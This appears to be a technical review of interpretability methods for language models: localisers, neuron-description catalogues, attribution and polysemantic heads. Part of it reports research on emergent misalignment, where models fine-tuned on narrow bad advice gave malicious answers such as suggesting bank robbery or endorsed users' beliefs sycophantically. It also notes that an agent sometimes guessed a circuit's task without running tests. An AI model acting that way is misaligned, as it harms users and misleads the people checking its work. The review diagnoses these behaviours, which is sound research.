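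The separation also depends on keeping the list short. In Qwen2.5 32B, changing the top 0.1 per cent of units lowered performance by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points outside it. Changing the top 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. Lengthening a shortlist to avoid missing relevant units will therefore also bring in more units that affect other functions.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, directly compared the two ways of ranking. They looked for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models, first ranking neurons by activity times gradient. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt predictions of Chinese text more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

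They then ranked neurons by the difference in activity between the two languages, which is closer to what a localiser does. Of the nine models they tested this way, seven had selective English neurons and seven had selective Chinese ones. So the choice of ranking can determine whether a model appears to have English neurons.

### Are random units a strong enough control?

Random units are a weak control for an ablation test. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew theirs from anywhere else in the model, but the language units were clustered in certain layers. Some of the extra damage from ablating the language units could come from concentrating the ablation in a few layers, or from removing units that are unusually active on all text. A fairer control would use random units that match the selected ones in layer and typical activity.

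The selected units' advantage over random units can also shrink to two or three points when the ablation changes. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 5 per cent of units instead of the top 1 per cent, accuracy fell by 15.2 points, against 12.7 for random units. When they ablated 1 per cent but set the units to an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points, against 5.8 for random units.

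Units selected for a different function are a more informative control than random units. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes ablating units associated with Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and has little grammar, and units associated with Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. Ablating either set did more damage than ablating random units, but in a standard model the overall language score soon fell to about the same low level with both. A comparison with random units alone would have made both sets look successful without showing whether their effects differed.

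### From a region to a computation

A localiser is most useful for deciding where to look first. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran their localiser separately on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Agreement units were mostly in MLP blocks, while units for links between distant words, such as "what" and "buy" in "What did she want to buy?", were mostly in attention blocks. Units for subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers.

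Someone who wants to know why a model writes "is" after "The parents" could start with the MLP blocks in those layers, but the number-detecting latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* were in early layers. The localiser could easily miss such units because it records activity only at the last token, which may come several words after the subject.

The comparison also uses complete sentences, so a selected unit may respond to a wrong verb that the model has already read. A unit that only does this cannot have caused the model to choose that verb. The ablation test does not show whether a unit affects the choice of verb, because it compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which also depend on the words after the verb.

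In Mistral 7B, the list for a single type of agreement contains 1,310 units, all with the same label. Some may encode whether the subject is singular or plural, others may raise the score of a verb form, and others may only detect an error. To tell these roles apart, a researcher still has to measure what each unit responds to and what it changes at particular words, as Yao and colleagues did for their circuit of 19 units.

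## Searching the descriptions for the cause of an error

TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Both answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests that the models could compare decimals but had treated these numbers as something else, such as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

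Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce used it as a test case in *Monitor* (October 2024), which introduced an interface for exploring a catalogue of neuron descriptions. Choi and colleagues had made the catalogue from the texts that activate each neuron most. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented Monitor as a way to understand puzzling behaviour in models. The case is useful because it covers each step from a wrong answer, through the descriptions, to an intervention on the neurons.

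### From a wrong answer to 500 neurons

Monitor starts from the model's answer to a question. It lists the neurons that were most active, or those with the highest attribution for a chosen part of the answer. The list is too long to read comfortably, so Monitor groups neurons with similar descriptions.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how the grouping works. GPT-4o mini first shortens each description. Another model converts the short versions into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then merges the closest groups until the average distance between those that remain exceeds a fixed threshold. Finally, GPT-4o mini writes a title for each group and rates how alike its members are.

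For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included Bible verses and dates. Both could explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. The model might be treating the digits after the point as a whole number, as a reader would in a verse or a date.

Meng and colleagues then searched the whole catalogue, including neurons not in the original list. They found the 500 neurons, about 0.1 per cent of the model's total, whose descriptions best matched a phrase such as "Bible verses", and set their activations to zero.

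The intervention was essential because a group's title is weak evidence of what caused an answer. Dasdan and colleagues point out that nobody checks the titles against the neurons' activations. They used Transluce's tools on 54 moral prompts, and some of the prominent titles and descriptions merely repeated the prompt's setting. When they varied the switching mechanism in a trolley problem, words for the mechanism appeared in the descriptions of some highly ranked neurons. A group about Bible verses could likewise appear because "9.11" looks like a verse number, even if those neurons have no effect on the answer.

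### The test on 1,280 comparisons

The researchers tested the model on 1,280 comparisons of numbers, with these results:

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons matching "Bible verses" | 76% |
| Combined set, with other suspected concepts | 77% or 79% |

Removing the Bible-verse neurons corrected about 270 more answers than it spoiled. With this many comparisons, the sampling error on each figure is two or three percentage points, so the improvement is real for these questions. Meng and colleagues give the result for the combined set as 77 per cent in one place and 79 per cent in another, but the discrepancy matters little because the extra neurons added at most three points on either figure. With the Bible-verse neurons removed, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong, so either the Bible is not the whole explanation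 or the search missed some of the neurons responsible.

A score of 55 per cent is not enough to tell whether a model is guessing or consistently applying the wrong rule. Across all pairs that set one decimal digit against two after the same whole number, such as 9.8 and 9.11, someone who always picked the number with more digits as the larger would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

American rock climbers grade a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.9, so a model could also learn the wrong order from text about climbing. But removing neurons with descriptions about climbing did not bring a similar improvement. A plausible story and matching descriptions were therefore not enough to show that a set of neurons contributed to the error, and the researchers needed the ablation to find out whether it did.

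### Why did removing the neurons help?

Meng and colleagues suggest that removing the neurons may simply have reduced activity about the Bible, which is irrelevant to arithmetic, and so given the numbers themselves more influence on the answer. They do not treat the result as proof that the model mistakes decimals for Bible verses.

The comparison with random neurons does little to rule this out. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) removed neurons at random from the same model, and accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks only after nearly 10 per cent were gone. Removing 0.1 per cent at random would probably change almost nothing. Many random neurons are also probably close to inactive on a question about decimals, so setting them to zero would have little effect. The climbing neurons may be close to inactive on such a question too.

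Another possibility is that the neurons are polysemantic and do something in number comparisons that their descriptions leave out. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in this kind of model adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes it less likely that the neurons have several unrelated functions, but a single function can still be useful in several contexts. For example, a neuron that signals "this one comes later" could affect comparisons of decimals but be most active on Bible verses, so its description would mention only the Bible.

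The researchers also chose the concepts by looking at examples they later used in the test. The improvement is too large to be explained by chance in sampling, but it may depend on those particular numbers or that wording. Searching for several concepts and reporting the best one would also make the catalogue look more reliable than it is.

### Experiments that could settle it

As with the localisers, neurons chosen for something else would make a better control than random ones. Researchers could retrieve sets of 500 neurons for topics such as cooking or contract law, matched to the Bible-verse neurons in layer, activity and weight size. If removing these sets also raised accuracy to about 76 per cent, the improvement would have nothing to do with the Bible. Weight size should match because *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* found that removing neurons with large weights cut one benchmark score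 from 0.496 to 0.295, although it did not cause a complete collapse.

Activation patching could test whether the neurons represent the numbers as verses. Researchers would record the neurons' activity on "Which verse comes later, 9:8 or 9:11?" and copy it into the model as it processes the question about decimals. If the Bible explanation is right, the model should make more mistakes. Copying activity from a question about prices, such as $9.80 and $9.11, should lead to fewer. Removing the neurons should also make the model worse at putting verses in order. If it remained just as good at ordering verses while improving at decimals, "Bible verses" would probably be the wrong description of the neurons.

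Meng and colleagues could also have split their results by type of question. Verse order and decimal order disagree about 9.8 and 9.11, but they agree about 9.1 and 9.12. A model that stops reading decimals as verses should improve only on questions where the two orders disagree, whereas a model with fewer distractions might improve on both types. For a fair test, the phrases should come from one set of comparisons and the scores from another with different numbers and wording, and each pair should be presented both ways round.

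Finally, nobody knows how many of the 500 neurons mattered. Researchers could find out by removing smaller and smaller subsets. If 20 neurons accounted for the whole improvement, the search's precision would be 4 per cent. That could still be far better than chance, but most of the shortlist would be irrelevant to the error.

### Other explanations of the same error

The split by type of question matters because several other explanations do not involve the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the way models divide numbers into tokens. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", while "9.9" becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares 11 with 9. If so, neurons for verses and dates could be active because the text has the same form as a verse or date, without causing the mistake.

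*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) suggests that models represent a number digit by digit instead of as a single quantity. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers that differed in only one digit. A model that represented quantities should confuse 500 and 501 more easily than 500 and 600, but how close the numbers were made no significant difference to Llama's mistakes. This makes it easier to see how a model could handle the digits correctly and still get the size wrong, though it doesn't explain why a model would pick 9.11 in particular as the larger number.

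A simpler possibility is that the model favours one answer whatever the numbers are. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, asked "Is a > b?" For decimals of different lengths, Gemma was right every time the correct answer was "Yes" but only 15 per cent of the time when it was "No". Its overall accuracy was about 58 per cent, close to Llama's 55 per cent. Gemma did just as badly with decimals of equal length, where reading the digits as a whole number gives the right order, so its main problem was a bias towards "Yes".

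The study used gradients to estimate how strongly each of the 9,216 neurons in the last layer pushed the model towards wrong answers, then ranked them. Removing the worst 50 substantially improved accuracy, with similar results on questions not used in the ranking, and removing about ten gave much of the benefit. The author spent only about 15 hours on the research, and Llama may not share Gemma's bias. Still, the result shows that neurons can cause wrong comparisons without representing a mistaken idea about numbers, and a catalogue might give such neurons almost any label.

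### Later tests

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) is the closest follow-up on Llama itself. In its tests, the model always ranked 9.11 above 9.8 with one prompt format and never did with another. Sandoval picked eight neurons in the middle layers that were more active when the model failed, and tried to steer them towards their values from a correct run. This never fixed the answer, but copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the correct run did.

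This experiment does not replicate Transluce's, because Sandoval chose the neurons by their activity and altered far fewer of them. The evidence is also weak. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which format produces the error. Of the five pairs of numbers tested, only two clearly produced it, and the repair worked on one of them. Sandoval repeated the main tests a thousand times, but at a setting where the model should nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the repetitions add little evidence.

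The effect of format fits TechNode's report that a few extra words could correct the answer. It also means the 76 per cent figure might not hold if the question were worded differently. If the model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly, as Sandoval reports, neither verse order nor tokenisation is a complete explanation, since both predict an error on that pair.

A user commenting on Transluce's launch announcement described applying its method to a different problem. The user asked Llama how many rs are in "berry", and the model answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is weak evidence that the association with rupees caused the error, because it comes from one question with no control, and the user might not have reported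 a failed attempt.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested retrieval more systematically. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose neurons using each neuron's description, the texts that activated it most and a readout of what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This is good evidence that people can find useful neurons by what they represent, but weaker evidence for searching descriptions alone, because the selection also used information about output.

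### What explaining a comparison would take

Transluce's experiment found neurons that interfere with a correct answer, but not the neurons that compare the numbers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a mechanism for the comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size. It traces how the model chooses the larger number when given prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is".

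The model represents the size of each number along its own direction in the residual stream. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations. Six neurons in that layer then respond to particular ranges of numbers or compare the two within a limited range. Six more in layer 15 combine the results to signal which number is larger.

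Hindupur and colleagues checked these steps by patching. When they copied the relevant activity from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activity evidently represented the fact that the first number was larger, rather than the number 60 itself. Holding the 12 neurons at their original values made such patches much less effective, which is evidence that the comparison passes through them.

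Their account covers only two-digit whole numbers with different first digits, so it does not explain the mistake about 9.11. They also do not claim the model needs this route, since it may have others. But their account predicts what happens when a researcher changes a particular quantity inside the model, which the description "Bible verses" does not.

It also suggests why the equivalent neurons in Llama might be hard to find by searching a catalogue. A neuron that compares two numbers only when both are in the forties might well be described as "numbers between 40 and 50", so someone searching for "comparing numbers" could easily miss it.

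## Attribution first, descriptions second

Searching a catalogue can miss a neuron whose description doesn't mention its role in the behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by first scoring every unit for its effect on the behaviour, then reading the descriptions of the units with the highest scores. A high-scoring neuron with a poor description stays on the shortlist, though it may be hard to interpret.

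Attribution makes this practical because it scores every neuron at once. But researchers have to repeat the scoring for each new behaviour, and they need prompts that reliably produce that behaviour.

### The neurons behind "Austin"

Arora and colleagues worked in this order to explain how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of it. This left 257 neurons, about one in 1,800.

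They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in their circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. These neurons are always active and seemed to provide no useful information about any particular task. Adding up five logits may make such neurons more prominent than taking a logit difference would.

The researchers then read the remaining neurons' descriptions in Transluce's catalogue and picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The two "say" groups promote particular answers, while the other four represent things the question mentions or, for Texas, implies.

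To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, choosing the factor separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. The "state" neurons may have had no effect because other neurons serve the same function, or because the model doesn't need them once it has "capital" and "Dallas".

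The six groups match the steps that Lindsey and colleagues found in one of Anthropic's models in 2025. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, since they studied a different model and a different type of unit. But they set out to replicate the earlier work and chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, so their selection could explain some of the match. The steering test also doesn't show how much the other 234 neurons contribute to the answer.

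Their test of a single neuron is more convincing, because it covers 50 questions and keeps the neuron's activation closer to normal. The neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, which was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL.

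### Would a search have found the same neurons?

All four neurons in the "say a capital" group have the word "capital" in their descriptions, so a search would probably have found them. Other neurons would have been much harder to find. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

Clearer examples come from the agreement test, in which the model has to choose between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". For these prompts, Arora and colleagues listed the highest-scoring neurons with their catalogue descriptions. The top neuron at the word "secretaries" has one description about the Portuguese word "podem" and another about "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers read the texts that activate it and found that its negative activations were on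 plural subjects in English, such as "they". "Podem" is a plural verb form meaning "they can", so the first description gives an example of the pattern without identifying it.

The top neuron just before the verb has a similar problem. The researchers concluded that it deals with singular nouns and third-person pronouns, but the description of its positive activations mentions only the words "it" and "may". Someone searching the descriptions for "singular" or "plural subjects" would probably have missed both neurons. Once attribution had shortlisted them, the researchers could work out what each neuron did by reading the texts that activated it.

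Researchers can sometimes do without descriptions. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and computed each neuron's attribution on every one. They then looked for neurons whose scores separated sums ending in a particular digit from all the others. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose scores ranked a random pair of sums, one ending in that digit and one not, in the same order at least 90 per cent of the time. This method needs labelled examples, but it identifies a neuron's role from its contribution to the task.

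### Clusters of neurons with similar roles

*ADAG* automates the grouping that Arora and colleagues did by hand. It puts neurons in the same cluster if they depend on similar earlier tokens and have similar effects on the likely next tokens. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. The researchers set the number of clusters to 64 for the 50 questions about capitals, and language models wrote the labels.

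They then set the neurons in one cluster at a time to zero. For the Dallas question, they report results for 25 clusters, including these:

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
| "Capital city initiation" | "Austin" 87.9%, "Texas" 9.3% |
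| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" 98.4%, "Texas" 1.2% |

Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster seems to lower the model's confidence about which state the question refers to, as the cluster's label would suggest. "Austin" remained the most likely answer, so other neurons probably carry some of the same information.

Removing most of the other clusters had little effect, and the probability of "Austin" stayed above 94 per cent in 22 of the 25 cases. Clusters with labels such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada" passed the attribution threshold, but removing either one changed the probability by less than half a percentage point. A cluster with high attribution therefore did not always have a large effect when removed, although some of these clusters may duplicate one another's function.

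The same procedure found a possible cause of an error. On a question whose correct answer was "Atlanta", the model ranked "Georgia" higher. Removing a cluster labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, at 43.6 per cent against 34.0 for "Georgia". Removing any one of the other 19 clusters tested left "Georgia" as the most likely answer. But removing the "state name bias" cluster also cut the probability of "Sacramento" on a question about California from about 94 per cent to 74, so the removal is not a general repair.

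### Two shortlists of 100 latents

OpenAI compared shortlists directly while studying a more serious problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, one suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

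Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find the cause of the misalignment. They compared the latents' average activity on 44 prompts before and after the training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest latent, named "toxic persona", ranked tenth by increase in activity. Six of the ten ranked below 200th, so a shortlist of the top 100 would have contained only four of them. Some of the ten also have descriptions that would be hard to connect with malicious advice, such as first-person prose and fan fiction.

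Ranking latents by how much their activity rose also leaves out those whose activity fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reports that the latent with the largest drop in activity responds to instructions and explanations. Raising its activity brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Many of the latents that could restore good behaviour had little effect when the researchers lowered their activity in the original model, so testing only whether a latent could cause misalignment would have missed them.

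In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ranked latents by attribution instead. They sampled several answers to the same prompt from one misaligned model, and paired an answer that showed the bad behaviour with one that did not. For each latent, they estimated how much its activity on the prompt had favoured the bad answer over the good one. They averaged these estimates over all the pairs and kept the 100 latents with the highest averages. For comparison, they also shortlisted the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

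They did this for two models. One had been trained on inaccurate health information and showed emergent misalignment. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. To test each latent, they lowered it in the misaligned model to see whether the answers improved, and raised it in a well-behaved model to see whether they got worse.

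In both cases, and in both directions, the attribution shortlist contained more latents that changed the behaviour. The average change was also larger.

The activity shortlist can miss causes because training changes many latents that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A model trained on health advice might have more active latents for medical terms, which would take up places on the list. A latent whose activity barely changed could still matter a lot if the answer is very sensitive to it, and one that is equally active in both models would not make the list even if it helps produce the bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the activity method to do even worse after broader training, which would change more behaviours at once.

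The comparison does not isolate the benefit of attribution. The attribution shortlist came from two answers by the same model, while the activity shortlist came from two different models, so some of attribution's advantage could come from the closely matched answers. In the steering tests, lowering a latent in the misaligned model is better evidence that it was causing the bad behaviour than raising it in a well-behaved model, which shows only that the latent can produce that behaviour.

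### Why activity is a poor guide to effect

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found the same weakness in more ordinary tasks. They gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents using a method based on links between their activity and the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Gradients closely predicted both results.

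They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so the totals are better evidence. Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where ablation had any effect. A linear model fitted to the latent's activity was right in only 17 to 35 per cent of them. That is worse than guessing, probably because the linear model used activity only at the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier tokens.

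Guo and colleagues also prove that, under broad assumptions, observing activity is not enough to determine the effect of an ablation. Ordinary texts only show how the output varies across the patterns of activity they produce, and an ablation can create a pattern that none of them produce. Two models could agree on every text but respond to that pattern in opposite ways. Any score that depends only on the observed activity and outputs would be the same for both models, even though ablation would affect them differently. Gradients provide the missing information because they measure how the model would respond to a small change.

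*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a related finding by Arad and colleagues that the latents which detect a concept hardly overlap with those which control it in the output. In the paper's own steering experiments, latents chosen by attribution generally had larger effects than those chosen by how closely their activity followed the concept.

### A latent that looks like political argument

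The same latent had the highest attribution in both of OpenAI's case studies. It also steered a well-behaved model towards the bad behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either shortlist. Raising its activity increased misalignment by 53 per cent in one case and inappropriate endorsement of the user's beliefs by 40 per cent in the other.

GPT-5 described the texts that most activate this unit as "long-form political argumentation" on subjects such as public policy and ideological conflict. Someone searching two million descriptions for the reason a model gives criminal advice, or agrees too readily with its user, would have no reason to pick that one.

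The latent's effects on the output provide better clues. The words it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and when Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered a model with it, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text. They named it the "provocative" latent on this basis. A catalogue that described latents' effects on the output might have led a searcher to it, at least if they were investigating malicious answers. It is still unclear why a provocative style should make a model endorse a user's beliefs, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing say the connection needs further study.

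### Having language models label the circuit

Attribution can leave hundreds of units for someone to interpret. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher can take one to two hours to group and label the units in a single circuit. They had GPT-5 mini do this for Gemma 2 2B, using latents from transcoders as the units. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP block computes. GPT-5 mini first described each latent that had passed the attribution stage, based on five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the descriptions into groups.

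Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about states and half about countries. In 97 of them, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It missed the step in two, and in the last one the circuit contained no latent for that step. Suppressing these groups generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, so the labels were more than plausible guesses from the wording of the question.

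They also compared the automatic groups with human ones for 15 other circuits. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten latents belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 81 to 83 per cent for automatic groups of similar size. This test probably favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from descriptions like those in the test. When the model instead had to pick out texts that activated the group, it scored about 82 per cent for both kinds of group.

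The labels were less useful for arithmetic, where they were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation. This may be because of neurons like the addition neurons that Arora and colleagues found. A label such as "numbers" would be accurate for a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7, but it would leave out that the neuron tracks those sums in particular.

The whole process cost about five cents for a small circuit of 40 to 80 latents and about 60 cents for one with 585. This weakens the case for describing every unit in advance. At Transluce's price of $0.046 per neuron, describing only the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would cost about $12, compared with $21,000 for the whole model. Researchers would still benefit from a shared collection of activating texts, like the one on Neuronpedia that Patel and colleagues used.

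Labels like these are hard to verify because nobody knows for certain what the parts of a real model do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, therefore used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The models' circuits contain 163 attention heads and MLP blocks with known roles. Language model agents received each circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. The agents examined one part at a time, proposed what it did and wrote code to test the proposal by intervention.

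With four language models, the agents chose the right role from a list of five for 67 to 79 per cent of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. Their written descriptions were less accurate, averaging 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 means fully correct. They identified the overall task of between 25 per cent (with Qwen3-Coder) and 83 per cent (with Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the circuits.

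The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted what they observed, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code successfully 93 per cent of the time but designed weaker tests. When Khan and colleagues gave the same Claude model no set procedure, it carried out an intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

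They also tried the agents on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the ten parts and GPT-5.4's for six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small transformers, got only one right. It often treated a part whose activity was related to the answer as helping to produce that answer, even when interventions showed that the part had little effect.

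## Units that do different things in different contexts

Attribution can shortlist a unit for what it does on one set of prompts, but a catalogue usually has a single description of that unit for all texts. The description can mislead if the unit does several unrelated things, or if it does one general thing that looks different in each task.

### Several functions or one general function

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of neuron 1929 in the image classifier ResNet50, a polysemantic unit that was highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. A catalogue that called it a lipstick detector would correctly describe some of its activity, but someone searching the catalogue for the cause of a mistake about boars would not find it.

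A head can also get different labels in different contexts while doing the same thing in each. Researchers studying how GPT-2 small chooses a name to complete a sentence called heads like head 7 in layer 10 "negative name movers", because they lower the score of the correct name. Others studying repeated sequences called them "anti-induction" heads. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found that one function explains both labels. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 7 attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on predictions for ordinary web text remained.

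Both older labels were accurate for their tasks, but someone asking why a model avoids repeating "love" wouldn't search for either. This head needs a single, more general entry rather than the extra entries that would help with the lipstick neuron.

It can be hard to tell the two cases apart. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that performs succession, moving one step along a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". The researchers ablated the head's direct effect on 128 random passages and sorted the predictions that got worse into categories. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's benefit. The head also helped with items further along a sequence, which is close to succession, and with acronyms such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", which seems unrelated. Another 28.7 per cent of the benefit fitted none of the categories.

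Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks, because the ten main latents were all closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. Ten latents is a small sample and the judgements were subjective, so they checked one head by ablation. This head copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. Ablating it harmed both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

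Estimates like this depend on how finely people divide up functions. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. The median head's most common operation received only 23 per cent of its attention, not counting "sink" tokens, which absorb attention when a head has nothing to contribute. However, several operations differ only in how far back the attended token is, so a head that just attends to nearby words would count as mixed. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local.

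*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a simpler confusion, caused by words with several meanings. A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word.

### A head for line widths, years and long words

In May 2026 Luger and colleagues published case studies of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including some that earlier researchers had labelled. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had studied how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text. One of the heads attends from a line break to an earlier one and computes the width of the line, with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters.

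On ordinary text, this "line width" head does two other things. The model's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" back to "1". The head also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at fitted one of these two functions or the line-width one.

They also compared the token pairs that produced the head's largest outputs, using both the vectors the head matches tokens with and the vectors it outputs. The three kinds of pair formed separate clusters, which suggests that they differ in the head's computation as well as to a human reader. A stronger test would be to split the head into three parts and check that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this.

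Even the label "links the parts of years" was inaccurate. When the researchers ran the same prompt with different years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the attributions had shown this limit. Someone who relied on the label would expect the head to matter for 1990 and could waste time investigating it.

Ablation alone doesn't separate the functions of a polysemantic head, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) warns. If a model continued a historical letter badly without the line width head, the cause could be the loss of the head's function for years, long words or line breaks. Researchers could narrow this down by ablating the head only at the last three digits of each year.

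A head's different functions can be easier to tell apart than a neuron's. A head can add different information to the residual stream in different directions, so its output can show which function it is performing. A neuron has only one output direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers and researchers both have to use other neurons to tell which one applies.

### A function too general to test

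The second head in the case studies got its label from multiple-choice questions. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A small group of heads attended to the option on which a "correct answer" latent was active, more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. This brought the letter B to the position where the model had to answer. Kamath and colleagues name each head for its role on the prompt under study and do not expect that to be its only role. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls a head an "answer selection head" if answer selection is at least one of its mechanisms.

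Luger and colleagues looked at the texts that most activate one such head and found that none contained a multiple-choice question. The head was also active in sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it copied information from a place the model had marked as relevant. This time the vectors formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters.

The latents involved were different in each context, so the researchers tested whether the head treats them alike. They passed the "correct answer" latent through the weights the head uses to decide where to attend, and looked for other latents that ended up close to it. The closest ones marked relevant content in other kinds of text, though they had pointed in unrelated directions before reaching the head. The same test on the line width head's year function found only latents about years.

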